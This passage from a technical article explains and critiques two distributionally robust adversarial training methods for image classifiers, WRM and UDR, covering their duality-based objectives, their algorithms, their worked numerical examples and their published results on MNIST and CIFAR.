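Sinha and colleagues turned the dual into a training method by leaving out its outer minimisation. They fix $\lambda$ before training and accept whatever budget results. Their paper, which appeared in October 2017, gave the first practical way to make adversarial examples from the dual. The method is usually called WRM, which Bui and colleagues expand as Wasserstein Risk Minimization.

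With squared Euclidean distance as the cost, WRM trains the model to minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\;\sup_{x'}\Big[L(\theta,x',y_i)-\lambda\lVert x'-x_i\rVert_2^2\Big].$$

This is the dual objective without the term for the budget.

### The algorithm

Each iteration has three steps:

1. Draw an image $x$ with label $y$ from the training data.
2. Starting from $x^0=x$, climb the penalised loss by gradient ascent, with step size $\alpha_t$:
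$$x^{t+1}=x^t+\alpha_t\Big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)-2\lambda\,(x^t-x)\Big).$$
3. Take an ordinary training step on the loss at the final image $\hat x$.

Where PGD projects the image back into a ball, WRM uses the term $-2\lambda(x^t-x)$ to pull it back towards its starting point. The pull grows with distance, so the image settles where the pull balances the gradient of the loss. Sinha and colleagues take 15 ascent steps. Training takes five to ten times as long as ordinary training, about the same as the other adversarial methods of the time.

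Step 3 treats $\hat x$ as a constant, although $\hat x$ depends on $\theta$. This is valid if $\hat x$ is the only peak of the penalised loss. The penalised loss is flat at its peak, so a slight shift in $\hat x$ doesn't change its value to first order.

### When the penalised loss has a single peak

Suppose that moving an image a distance $d$ changes the loss's input gradient by at most $Md$. Then the loss curves upwards at a rate of at most $M$ along any straight line, while the penalty curves downwards at a rate of $2\lambda$. If $2\lambda>M$, the penalised loss curves downwards everywhere, so it is concave with one peak, and gradient ascent converges to that peak quickly. Sinha and colleagues state the condition as $\lambda\ge M$ because their theorem also allows costs that curve only half as much as squared distance.

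For example, let the input be a single number, and suppose that moving it by $t$ raises the loss by $3t+2t^2$. The slope is $3+4t$, so $M=4$. The penalised gain is

$$3t+2t^2-\lambda t^2=3t-(\lambda-2)t^2,$$

which has its peak at $t=3/(2(\lambda-2))$ if $\lambda>2$.

| Price $\lambda$ | Best move $t$ | Rise in loss | Penalty | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 3.375 | 2.25 | 1.125 |
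| 3 | 1.5 | 9 | 6.75 | 2.25 |
| 2 or less | none | unlimited | | unlimited |

At $\lambda=5$ and a step size of 0.1, gradient ascent moves the input from 0 to 0.3, then 0.42, then 0.468. Each step removes 60% of the remaining distance to the peak, and after 15 steps the input is within one millionth of it. At $\lambda=2$ or less, the input keeps moving until it reaches the end of its allowed range.

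The same condition limits how far an image can move. At the peak, the gradient of the loss has length $2\lambda d$, where $d$ is the distance moved. If the gradient at the clean image has length $g$, it can have grown to at most $g+Md$. Therefore

$$d\le\frac{g}{2\lambda-M},$$

and at $\lambda=M$ no image moves further than $g/M$. In the example this limit is 3/4, the move in the table. Images that the model classifies confidently have small gradients and hardly move at all. At lower prices the algorithm still runs, but the penalised loss may have several peaks, and gradient ascent can stop at a poor one. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that WRM is then a heuristic, like its rivals.

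Training also provably converges above the threshold. After $T$ iterations, the average squared gradient of the training objective falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, as in ordinary training of a non-convex model. Stopping the inner search early adds an error that more training iterations do not remove.

### Smooth activations and the hardness of ReLU networks

The argument works only if $M$ is finite, which it isn't for most image classifiers. They usually use the ReLU activation function, $\max(0,u)$, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at $u=0$. For example, the loss $|t|=\max(0,t)+\max(0,-t)$ is the sum of two ReLUs. Subtracting $\lambda t^2$ from it gives peaks at $t=\pm1/(2\lambda)$ with a trough between them. Increasing $\lambda$ brings the peaks closer together but never merges them.

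Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend smooth activations such as the exponential linear unit (ELU), which equals $u$ for a positive input $u$ and $e^u-1$ for a negative one. Its slope is continuous and changes at a rate of at most 1.

They also adapt work by Katz and colleagues on network verification to prove that, for some ReLU networks, finding the perturbation with the highest loss is NP-hard when each pixel may vary within its own interval. The proof encodes a logical formula in the network's parameters, so that some perturbation reaches a given loss exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. An efficient way to find the worst perturbation would therefore solve every such logic problem efficiently, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

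This result applies to the worst networks, and a particular trained network may be much easier to attack. The proof also assumes that perturbations are confined to a box, as in a pointwise $\ell_\infty$ attack, although Sinha and colleagues cite it for the penalised problem too. Smooth activations alone are not sufficient, because the penalised objective for an ELU network can also have many peaks if the price is low.

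To determine how high the price must be, Sinha and colleagues bound $M$ layer by layer in a 2020 revision of their paper. One term in the bound is the square of the product of the layers' maximum stretching factors. With ten layers that can each double a distance, that term alone is $(2^{10})^2$, or more than a million. At such a price, images would barely move. Sinha and colleagues concede that a price high enough for the guarantee may give little robustness in practice, and that the bound is useless for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network.

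### The robustness certificate

After training, WRM can give an upper bound on the loss under attack. Let $\rho$ be the limit on the average squared distance, without the square root. With high probability over the draw of the training sample, the following holds for every $\rho$, $\lambda$ and $\theta$ at once:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[L]\;\le\;\lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\lambda(i)+e_n .$$

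Here $P$ is the population the sample came from, $W$ is the average transport cost, and $\phi_\lambda(i)$ is the best penalised loss for image $i$, as before. The statistical error $e_n$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ but grows with the complexity of the model. The first two terms are the weak-duality bound for the sample.

The bound is tightest at the budget that WRM uses on the training images, $\hat\rho=\frac1n\sum_i\lVert\hat x_i-x_i\rVert_2^2$. In the one-number example at $\lambda=5$, the bound on the rise in loss is $0.75+5\rho$, and the true worst case is $3\sqrt\rho+2\rho$. Both equal 2 at $\rho=0.25$, the squared distance in the first row of the table. At $\rho=1$ the bound is 5.75 and the true worst case is 5. Each value of $\lambda$ gives a straight line that touches the curve of worst-case loss at one budget and lies above it elsewhere.

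The certificate limits the average loss, which also limits the error rate. A misclassified image has $p_y\le1/2$, so its cross-entropy is at least $\log 2\approx0.693$. A certified loss of 0.1 therefore allows an error rate of at most about 14%. The guarantee also covers every pointwise Euclidean attack of radius $\sqrt\rho$, but it doesn't show which individual images are safe.

Sinha and colleagues warn that $e_n$ may be too large for security-critical uses, and they omit it from their plots. A bound for one fixed set of test images doesn't need it. With or without $e_n$, the bound requires the search to find the true maximum for every image. In their main experiment on MNIST, the penalised loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training images, so the plotted curve is not strictly a certificate for the other 2%.

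### Sinha and colleagues' experiments

The first test used points in the plane, labelled by whether they lay inside or outside a circle, with a gap between the classes. About 70% were inside, so most adversarial examples would come from pushing inner points outwards, and a robust boundary should leave extra room around the inner points. WRM at $\lambda=2$ moved the boundary further out than ordinary training or Euclidean FGSM did. The boundary was nearly circular with ELUs and lopsided with ReLUs.

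Sinha and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with ELUs on MNIST, using $\lambda\approx0.37$, which is 0.04 times the average Euclidean length of a digit image, 9.21. This value was too low to meet the concavity condition everywhere, and the 2020 revision calls the experiment "unprincipled" for that reason. They compared WRM with Euclidean versions of FGSM, iterated FGSM and PGD. To match budgets, they measured $\hat\rho$ after training WRM and gave each of the other methods a radius of $\sqrt{\hat\rho}$. All the models exceeded 99% accuracy on clean digits. WRM had the lowest error under both Euclidean and $\ell_\infty$ PGD attacks.

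At a larger budget, with $\lambda$ halved to about 0.18, more than 10% of the training images no longer had a concave search, and WRM's advantage over the other methods became less apparent. Sinha and colleagues also compared WRM with models trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks. WRM matched them at a small training budget. At a large one, it did better on clean images and under imperceptible attacks but worse under strong attacks, especially $\ell_\infty$ ones.

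They also tried WRM with squared $\ell_\infty$ distance as the cost. To handle this penalty's sparse gradient, which had deterred Staib and Jegelka, they alternate a gradient step on the loss with a step that reduces every pixel change above a common threshold. The threshold depends on $\lambda$ and on the changes themselves. The results followed the same pattern, though this version has no convergence guarantee.

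The 2020 revision adds experiments on photographs of 120 dog breeds. To meet the theory's conditions, Sinha and colleagues first froze a pretrained ResNet-50, perturbed its output features instead of pixels, and trained only a small ELU classifier on top. The bound on $M$ for this classifier was 822.5, and they set $\lambda=10^5$. They then trained the whole network on perturbed pixels at $\lambda=1$, without guarantees, and found WRM competitive with the other methods.

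The clearest gains came from a control task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, in which the adversary perturbs the system's next state during training. Each trial lasts at most 400 steps. When the researchers doubled the pole's mass, the robust controller lasted 334.0 steps on average, compared with 150.1 for the ordinary one. Under fivefold gravity, the averages were 398.5 and 189.8. The researchers did not compare the robust controller with any other adversarial method on this task.

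### Later tests and the comparison with UDR

Other groups have mostly found WRM weaker. In Staib and Jegelka's MNIST test, it did worse than their own multi-step method. *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) compared WRM with another distributional method on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The two performed similarly at attack budgets below 0.2, but WRM was clearly worse at larger budgets.

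In *Gradient Flow Sampler-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), WRM was not measurably more robust than ordinary training on MNIST. Under the strongest Euclidean PGD attack, its error was 29.2%, against 27.4% for ordinary training, a difference within one standard deviation. The paper attributes this to the non-convexity of the problem. The choice of the penalty $\lambda$ could matter too, since WRM approaches ordinary training as $\lambda$ rises.

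Bui and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison, on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and $\ell_\infty$ attacks of 8/255. They compared WRM at six fixed values of $\lambda$ with UDR-PGD, their own method applied to PGD training, which learns $\lambda$.

| Training method | $\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRM | 5 | 90.9% | 15.3% | 13.7% |
| WRM | 1 | 86.7% | 33.9% | 32.6% |
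| WRM | 0.5 | 83.7% | 40.9% | 39.8% |
| WRM | 0.25 | 79.4% | 45.4% | 43.6% |
| WRM | 0.1 | 71.6% | 47.5% | 45.2% |
| WRM | 0.05 | 65.0% | 46.6% | 43.4% |
| PGD adversarial training | none | 86.4% | 46.0% | 42.5% |
| UDR-PGD | learned | 86.4% | 48.9% | 44.8% |

Bui and colleagues call $\lambda=0.5$ WRM's best setting and include only that row in their main comparison. WRM is most robust at $\lambda=0.1$, where it scores 45.2% under AutoAttack. This is 0.4 points above UDR-PGD, a gap too small to be meaningful with 1,000 test images. But WRM loses about 15 points of clean accuracy at this setting. At $\lambda=1$, its clean accuracy is close to that of PGD training, but its robust accuracy is about ten points lower. Their conclusion that WRM does worse on this benchmark therefore holds even when $\lambda$ is chosen more favorably for WRM.

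The test was still a poor match for the method's theory. A standard ResNet-18 uses ReLUs, so no price satisfies the concavity condition. WRM penalises Euclidean distance, whereas the attacks and the PGD baseline used $\ell_\infty$. Changing each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 1.74.

The mismatch was extreme on MNIST, where the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 allows a Euclidean change of up to $0.3\times\sqrt{784}=8.4$, nearly the length of the average digit image. Under AutoAttack, WRM scored 4.5% and PGD training scored 88.9%. Sinha and colleagues had already reported that WRM falls behind under large $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Bui and colleagues got results similar to the original ones with the original small network, but found WRM much less effective on larger networks.

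This is a fair comparison for someone who wants a ReLU network to withstand $\ell_\infty$ attacks. It doesn't isolate the benefit of learning $\lambda$, because WRM and UDR-PGD also use different distances and training losses. A cleaner test would run UDR-PGD with $\lambda$ fixed at several values and change nothing else.

### The budget at a fixed price

A fixed $\lambda$ always corresponds to some budget, but the user has to run the attack to find out which one. The budget also changes during training. As the model becomes less sensitive to its inputs, its input gradients shrink, and the same $\lambda$ produces smaller perturbations. Sinha and colleagues had no FGSM baseline in their pole-balancing experiment because the budget implied by $\lambda$ changed with the controller, so they could not define a matching radius.

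When $\lambda$ is fixed, the other images in the sample no longer influence a perturbation through it. Bui and colleagues conclude that WRM is "fundamentally same as PGD" in that it uses only local information.

WRM applies the same penalty $\lambda$ on movement to every image, but it can still move images by different distances. If every search finds its true maximum, the perturbations are the worst possible attack on the current model for the total budget they use. In that case, WRM divides the budget optimally without comparing any two images. It cannot hold that budget at a chosen level, because large movements in one part of the sample never raise the penalty for the rest. Tuning $\lambda$ on the results of earlier runs does use information from the whole dataset, but only between training runs.

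## How Unified Distributional Robustness builds its adversarial examples

WRM omits the minimisation over $\lambda$ from the dual, and Bui and colleagues restore it in UDR. After each batch, UDR adjusts $\lambda$ according to how far the adversarial examples moved, then uses the new value in the attack on the next batch. It also changes the sample and the transport cost so that a single dual problem covers PGD adversarial training, TRADES and MART. The choice of transport cost matters at least as much as learning $\lambda$, because under some transport costs no budget can usefully pass from one image to another.

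### A sample of triples

In WRM, the loss that the attacker tries to raise depends only on the perturbed image $x'$ and its label $y$. The TRADES loss also depends on the clean image $x$, because its penalty compares the model's predictions on $x$ and $x'$. A distribution of perturbed images isn't enough to compute this penalty, because the pair $(x',y)$ doesn't include $x$.

Bui and colleagues solve this by keeping a spare copy. They replace each labelled image $(x,y)$ with the triple $z=(x,x,y)$, and an attack turns this into $z'=(x',x'',y')$ at a cost of

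$$c(z,z')=c_{\mathcal X}(x,x')+\infty\cdot c_{\mathcal X}(x,x'')+\infty\cdot\mathbf 1\{y\ne y'\}.$$

Here $c_{\mathcal X}$ is an ordinary distance between images, and $\infty\cdot0$ counts as 0. Changing the second copy or the label has infinite cost, so an attack with finite average cost changes neither. For a cat photograph, the attack turns (photograph, photograph, "cat") into (perturbed photograph, photograph, "cat").

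Duality applies to triples as it does to pairs. Since only the first copy can move, the search over $z'$ shrinks to a search over $x'$, and the training problem becomes

$$\inf_{\theta,\;\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\epsilon+\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{x'}\big(g_\theta(x',x,y)-\lambda\,c_{\mathcal X}(x',x)\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

There is no $p$-th root, so $\epsilon$ limits the average cost directly. The risk function $g_\theta$ may depend on the perturbed image, the clean image and the label. The problem minimises over both $\theta$ and $\lambda$, so a training loop can take a descent step on each in turn.

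The triples are one way to build a distributional version of TRADES. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) bases its version on a sensitivity analysis of the worst-case loss.

### The three risk functions

Each UDR method has its own $g_\theta$, which adds a term for the clean image to a term for the perturbed one.

| Method | Clean image | Perturbed image |
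|---|---|---|
| UDR-PGD | $\mathrm{CE}(h_\theta(x),y)$ | $\beta\,\mathrm{CE}(h_\theta(x'),y)$ |
| UDR-TRADES | $\mathrm{CE}(h_\theta(x),y)$ | $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(h_\theta(x'),h_\theta(x))$ |
| UDR-MART | $\mathrm{BCE}(h_\theta(x),y)$ | $\beta\,(1-[h_\theta(x)]_y)\,\mathrm{KL}(h_\theta(x'),h_\theta(x))$ |

BCE is MART's modified cross-entropy, $-\log p_y-\log(1-\max_{k\ne y}p_k)$. On CIFAR-10, $\beta$ is 6 for UDR-TRADES and 5 for UDR-MART, the same values as in the original TRADES and MART.

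These versions differ slightly from the original methods. UDR-PGD includes a clean-image term that Mądry and colleagues' objective lacks, although Bui and colleagues drop it in their experiments with a larger network. The original MART makes its adversarial examples by raising the cross-entropy, whereas UDR-MART raises the KL divergence.

The clean-image terms don't contain $x'$, so they affect training but have no direct effect on the attack. MART's factor $1-[h_\theta(x)]_y$ should affect the attack, at least in the exact problem. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on one image and 0.2 on another, their factors are 0.01 and 0.8, so the same divergence adds 80 times as much risk on the second image. With the same penalty $\lambda$ on moving either image, an exact attacker would move the second much more readily.

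### Theorem 1: the cut-off cost and a price of zero

To recover standard adversarial training, Bui and colleagues cut the cost off at the budget:

$$\tilde c_{\mathcal X}(x,x')=\begin{cases}c_{\mathcal X}(x,x') & \text{if } c_{\mathcal X}(x,x')\le\epsilon,\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Their Theorem 1 says that, with this cost, the dual problem has the same value as the pointwise one, in which each image moves to its own worst point in $B_\epsilon(x)$. The proof is short. At any positive price the attacker cannot leave the ball, so each image contributes

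$$\lambda\epsilon+\sup_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)}\big(g_\theta-\lambda c_{\mathcal X}\big)=\sup_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)}\big(g_\theta+\lambda(\epsilon-c_{\mathcal X})\big)\;\ge\;\sup_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)}g_\theta .$$

The inequality holds because $c_{\mathcal X}\le\epsilon$ everywhere in the ball. As $\lambda$ falls to zero, the extra term vanishes, leaving the pointwise attack.

The minimum over $\lambda$ therefore lies at $\lambda=0$. If no single image may move further than $\epsilon$, the average movement cannot exceed $\epsilon$ either, so the limit on the average adds no restriction and its multiplier $\lambda$ is zero. Strictly, the proof treats $\lambda=0$ itself as an unrestricted search over all images, so the minimum is a limit approached as $\lambda$ decreases to zero.

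Bui and colleagues conclude that PGD training, TRADES and MART are special cases of their UDR counterparts, which have a "richer expressiveness capacity". The theorem does show that the framework contains them, but at the point where $\lambda$ carries no information from one image to another. If the cut-off were larger than the average budget, say $2\epsilon$ for each image and $\epsilon$ on average, the attacker could choose which images to move further, and $\lambda$ could be positive.

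Bui and colleagues read Blanchet and Murthy's duality theorem as requiring a finite cost, so they replace the infinite cost of leaving the ball with a large finite cost $m$. An attack with an average cost below $\epsilon$ can then move less than $\epsilon/m$ of the weight outside the ball. If the risk never exceeds $L$, that weight adds at most $L\epsilon/m$, which goes to zero as $m$ grows.

### Softening the cut-off

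The cut-off cost has no usable gradient outside the ball. The algorithm uses a softened version,

$$\hat c_{\mathcal X}(x,x')=\begin{cases}c_{\mathcal X}(x,x') & \text{if } c_{\mathcal X}(x,x')<\epsilon,\\[2pt] \epsilon+\dfrac{c_{\mathcal X}(x,x')-\epsilon}{\tau} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\tau>0$ is called the temperature. Inside the ball, an extra unit of distance costs 1. Outside, it costs $1/\tau$. At $\tau=1$ the softened cost is just the distance, and the problem is the ordinary Wasserstein one with a fully shared budget. As $\tau$ approaches 0 the cost approaches the hard cut-off, and sharing disappears.

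Suppose a sample has two inputs, A and B, and $\epsilon=1$. Moving A a distance $d$ raises its risk by $3d$. Moving B a distance $d$ raises its risk by $8d-8d^2$, which peaks at 2 when $d=0.5$. A pointwise attacker moves A by 1 and B by 0.5. This raises the average risk by 2.5 and leaves half of B's allowance unused.

With the hard cut-off, the dual objective for prices up to 3 is

$$h(\lambda)=\lambda+\tfrac12\Big[(3-\lambda)+\tfrac{(8-\lambda)^2}{32}\Big].$$

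This equals 2.5 at $\lambda=0$, 2.77 at $\lambda=1$ and 3.06 at $\lambda=2$, so the minimum is at zero and gives the pointwise answer. With the softened cost, the attacker can use part of B's unused allowance to move A further:

| Temperature $\tau$ | Best price $\lambda^*$ | A moves | B moves | Average rise in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no cut-off) | 3 | 1.69 | 0.31 | 3.39 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.30 | 0.41 | 2.91 |
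| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.05 | 0.48 | 2.58 |
| 0.0157 | 0.047 | 1.008 | 0.497 | 2.51 |
| Hard cut-off | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The best price is always $3\tau$, the price at which moving A beyond the ball just breaks even.

The row for 0.0157 matches the CIFAR-10 experiments, where Bui and colleagues set $\tau$ to twice the attack's step size of 2/255, so $\tau=4/255\approx0.0157$. Each brightness level beyond the eighth then uses as much of the budget as 64 levels inside the ball. If the attacker leaves one image unchanged and gives its eight levels to another, the second image moves only an eighth of a level further.

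Real images differ much more than A and B do. A model may be so confident about some images that moving them achieves almost nothing, and an exact attacker would not move them. At this temperature, sharing the budget can shrink many perturbations but hardly enlarge any. If nine images in ten stay where they are, the tenth can move just over nine levels instead of eight.

### The algorithm

UDR solves the softened problem only approximately. For each batch of $N$ images, it does the following:

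1. Add uniform random noise between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to every pixel, which gives the starting point $x_i^0$ for each image.
2. Repeat $k$ times. First push the image in the direction that raises the risk,
$$x_i^{\text{inter}}=x_i^n+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x g_\theta(x_i^n,x_i,y_i)\big),$$
and then pull it back along the gradient of the cost,
$$x_i^{n+1}=x_i^{\text{inter}}-\eta\lambda\,\nabla_x\hat c_{\mathcal X}(x_i^{\text{inter}},x_i).$$
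3. Clip every pixel to the range from 0 to 1. The result is the adversarial example $x_i^a$.
4. Update the price:
$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda-\eta_\lambda\Big(\epsilon-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\hat c_{\mathcal X}(x_i^a,x_i)\Big).$$
5. Take a training step on $\theta$ to lower the average of $g_\theta(x_i^a,x_i,y_i)$.

On CIFAR-10, $k=10$, $\eta=2/255$ and $\epsilon=8/255$. On MNIST, $k=40$, $\eta=0.01$ and $\epsilon=0.3$.

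UDR-TRADES and UDR-MART need the random start. At the clean image, the two predictions being compared are identical, so their KL divergence is zero, its minimum. The gradient there is also zero, so a first step from the clean image would leave it unchanged.

The push is the same as in PGD. The pull takes the place of PGD's projection, and Bui and colleagues describe it as an implicit projection onto a "soft ball". If the cost is half the squared Euclidean distance, its gradient inside the ball is $x^{\text{inter}}-x$, and the pull gives

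$$x^{n+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,x^{\text{inter}}+\eta\lambda\,x .$$

Every pixel moves back towards its original value by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of its change so far. Outside the ball, the fraction is $\eta\lambda/\tau$, which is $\lambda/2$ when $\tau=2\eta$.

WRM takes a single step along the combined gradient, which is closer to the dual. Bui and colleagues split the step because the cost gradient is much larger than the risk gradient. On MNIST, the entries of the risk gradient lay within ±0.0005, while those of the cost gradient reached ±0.3, 600 times larger. In a combined step, the penalty would outweigh the risk and pull the image back to where it started.

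Step 4 is gradient descent on the dual, whose slope in $\lambda$ is $\epsilon$ minus the average cost of the best perturbations. The update uses the perturbations from step 2, which may not be the best ones.

Some details of the implementation depart further from the dual. On CIFAR-10, the pull uses squared Euclidean distance but the $\lambda$ update measures cost in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so $\lambda$ penalises a different distance from the one used to update it. On MNIST, the pull uses $\ell_\infty$ too, on the grounds that only a small part of a digit image affects the prediction. But an $\ell_\infty$ penalty acts on only one pixel at a time, the drawback that deterred Staib and Jegelka, so forty pulls can affect at most 40 of an image's 784 pixels. The paper also defines the pull inconsistently, using the sign of the cost gradient in the main text but the gradient itself in the pseudocode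 and appendix. With the sign, every changed pixel would be pulled back by the same amount, however far it had moved.

### How the price limits a perturbation

Consider one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image under the squared Euclidean pull. Suppose that its risk gradient keeps the same sign for all ten steps, that it starts at its original value, and that the stronger pull applies once the pixel's own change reaches eight levels. Following the pseudocode gives these results:

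| Attack | Change after ten steps, in brightness levels |
|---|---|
| PGD | 8 |
| UDR, $\lambda=1$ | 6.1 |
| UDR, $\lambda=0.4$ | 8.0 |
| UDR, $\lambda=0.2$ | 12.7 |
| UDR, $\lambda=0$ | 20 |

At $\lambda=0.4$ the soft ball behaves much like PGD's hard ball. The push increases the pixel's change from 8 levels to 10, and the pull removes a fifth of that, which brings it back to 8. At $\lambda=0$ there is no pull, so only the number of steps limits the change.

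These figures don't depend on how steeply the risk rises in an image, because the sign function keeps the direction of each gradient entry and discards its size. An exact distributional attack needs those sizes to divide its budget, and WRM keeps them by stepping along the raw gradient. In UDR, $\beta$ and MART's factor $1-[h_\theta(x)]_y$ also have no effect on the push, because multiplying a gradient by a positive number doesn't change its signs. The 80-fold difference between the two images in the earlier MART example therefore doesn't affect how far either one moves. For the same model and the same $\lambda$, UDR-TRADES and UDR-MART make their adversarial examples in the same way.

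Perturbations can still differ in size. Where the risk peaks close to the original image, the gradient signs flip and the pixels move back and forth. Where a gradient entry is exactly zero, the sign step does not change the pixel. Bui and colleagues plotted the paths of adversarial examples in a two-dimensional dataset with three clusters. Points in the two clusters next to the decision boundary moved beyond the hard limit, while points in the distant cluster stayed near their starting positions. The sign step cannot compare clusters, so this pattern, though desirable for a shared budget, must come from the shape of the risk around each point.

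### One update of λ, beside a PGD step

Suppose that the attack on a batch of four images ends with costs of 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The budget is $\epsilon=0.03$ and the step size for $\lambda$ is 0.1. The mean cost is 0.035, so

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda-0.1\,(0.03-0.035)=\lambda+0.0005 .$$

Setting $\tau=1$ makes cost equal distance, so UDR can be compared with PGD. PGD would project the images at 0.04 and 0.05 back to 0.03 and leave the other two unchanged. UDR instead trains on all four at their present distances and pulls the next batch back slightly harder.

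"Slightly" is the right word. With $\eta=2/255$, an increase of 0.0005 in $\lambda$ raises the pull inside the ball by four millionths of a pixel's change. If every batch exceeded the budget by the same 0.005, $\lambda$ would need 800 updates to climb from 0 to 0.4, or about two passes through the CIFAR-10 training set in batches of 128. Starting from $\lambda_0$, its value after $T$ batches with mean costs $m_1,\dots,m_T$ is

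$$\lambda_T=\lambda_0+\eta_\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}(m_t-\epsilon),$$

a running total of how far the batches have gone over or under budget.

If we delete the image with cost 0.05, the other three perturbations stay the same under both PGD and UDR. They stay the same under UDR because step 2 treats each image separately and $\lambda$ changes only afterwards (leaving aside batch normalisation, as before). The two methods differ in the next batch. The mean cost of the remaining three images is exactly 0.03, so UDR doesn't raise $\lambda$.

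### The claim that a learned λ supplies global information

Bui and colleagues argue that UDR adds global information because its $\lambda$ adapts, and explain why in an appendix. Each adversarial image is pulled back toward its clean image with a strength proportional to $\eta\lambda$, and $\lambda$ depends on the average distance between adversarial and clean images. $\lambda$ rises when the adversarial images are too far away on average, which strengthens the pull on every later image, and falls when they are close, which weakens it.

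This describes the algorithm correctly, and the algorithm does let images influence one another, unlike PGD. It is still unclear how much information that influence carries.

In the exact dual, a single $\lambda$ is enough to divide the budget optimally, apart from ties. But solving the exact dual means optimizing $\lambda$ for the current model and the whole sample before fixing any perturbation. UDR instead estimates $\lambda$ from small batches and carries the estimate forward, so the $\lambda$ used on a given image comes from earlier batches, which contained other images and were attacked under older model parameters.

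$\lambda$ reflects how much the attacks on recent batches have cost on average, compared with the budget, so it doesn't show which other inputs are weak. Four images with a cost of 0.035 each produce the same update as four with costs of 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, or as three that haven't moved and one with a cost of 0.14. Similarly, if a classifier were fragile on cats and robust on trucks, and the fragility moved from cats to trucks without changing the average cost, $\lambda$ would take the same value.

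$\lambda$ also cannot direct an image towards another image or class, because it only multiplies the pull towards the image's own original. A different $\lambda$ may put the image at a different point before the next push, where the gradient signs may differ, but those signs still depend only on that image and the model.

In principle, one could record $\lambda$ after every batch of a UDR run, then train again with the same random seed, reading $\lambda$ from the list and skipping step 4. The adversarial examples would be identical. A learned $\lambda$ is therefore equivalent to a schedule, one number per batch, that makes the attack looser or tighter for all images alike. A useful experiment would replay the list from one run while training on a different dataset. If robustness did not drop, the benefit would come from having a good schedule and would depend little on information about the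 particular dataset.

### When λ falls to zero

In the two-dimensional example, Bui and colleagues found that $\lambda$ went to 0 from every starting value they tried, and more slowly when $\tau$ was smaller. They explain that during training in general, the average distance from the original images is usually below $\epsilon$, so the update keeps lowering $\lambda$ until it settles at 0. They attribute its stability there to a very small learning rate. The update rule doesn't stop $\lambda$ from becoming negative, although the dual requires $\lambda\ge0$, and a negative $\lambda$ would turn the pull into a second push.

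At $\lambda=0$ no information passes between images, so the attack is pointwise. It is PGD without the projection, unlike the PGD attack of Theorem 1. With the hard cut-off, the penalty for leaving the ball is infinite for every positive $\lambda$, so the constraint remains as $\lambda$ approaches zero. With the softened cost, the penalty is $\lambda/\tau$, which goes to zero with $\lambda$. On CIFAR-10 a pixel could then end up 28 levels from its original value, 8 from the random start and 20 from the ten steps.

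This is hard to reconcile with the perturbation sizes Bui and colleagues report for CIFAR-10, where no pixel had moved by more than $1.1\epsilon$ at the end of training. Either $\lambda$ was well above zero in that run, or their code limited the perturbations in a way the pseudocode omits.

Their explanation for the fall in $\lambda$ also has a gap. The update averages the softened cost, which can exceed $\epsilon$ even when the average distance is below it. If nine of ten CIFAR-10 images have moved 7 levels and one has moved 9, the average distance is 7.2 levels, under the budget of 8. But the image that moved 9 levels has a softened cost of 71.75 levels, which brings the average cost to about 13.5, so $\lambda$ rises. At this temperature, $\lambda$ can keep falling only if very few images are outside the ball, and the perturbations are then close to those that a pointwise limit would allow.

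Several of the same researchers soon took a different approach to global information. In *Global-Local Regularization Via Distributional Robustness*, Phan, Le and colleagues (2023) criticise existing distributionally robust methods because they "purely focus on local regularization", and call the dual "not computationally tractable" because of the minimisation over $\lambda$. They list UDR among work that applies distributional robustness to adversarial attacks. Instead of learning $\lambda$, they add a term to the training objective that depends on a whole batch of images. In their main theorem, this term uses only the clean images. The method draws perturbed versions of each image at random from the ball around it, favouring points where the loss is high or the prediction differs from the one on the clean image. The batch-wide term therefore affects the perturbations only through the model's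 parameters.

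## What training on UDR examples gained, and why

Bui and colleagues trained models in pairs, one with a method's usual pointwise attack and one with its UDR version. The UDR model was more robust in every comparison they published. On CIFAR-10 the gains were small, mostly between half a point and three points. Larger perturbations explain part of the gain more simply than shared information does. By the end of training, UDR's perturbations were about a tenth larger than PGD's.

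### Results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The main comparison used a small convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs in 100 classes. Training and test attacks both had an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 (about 2.5/255) on CIFAR-100. The evaluation used 200-step PGD on the full test sets and AutoAttack on 1,000 images from each.

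| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | MNIST, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.4% | 46.0% | 42.5% | 39.3% | 88.9% |
| UDR-PGD | 86.4% | 48.9% | 44.8% | 41.9% | 90.0% |
| TRADES | 80.8% | 51.9% | 49.1% | 46.7% | 90.9% |
| UDR-TRADES | 84.4% | 53.6% | 49.9% | 47.8% | 92.2% |
| MART | 81.9% | 53.3% | 48.2% | 44.8% | 90.6% |
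| UDR-MART | 80.1% | 54.1% | 49.1% | 48.5% | 92.3% |

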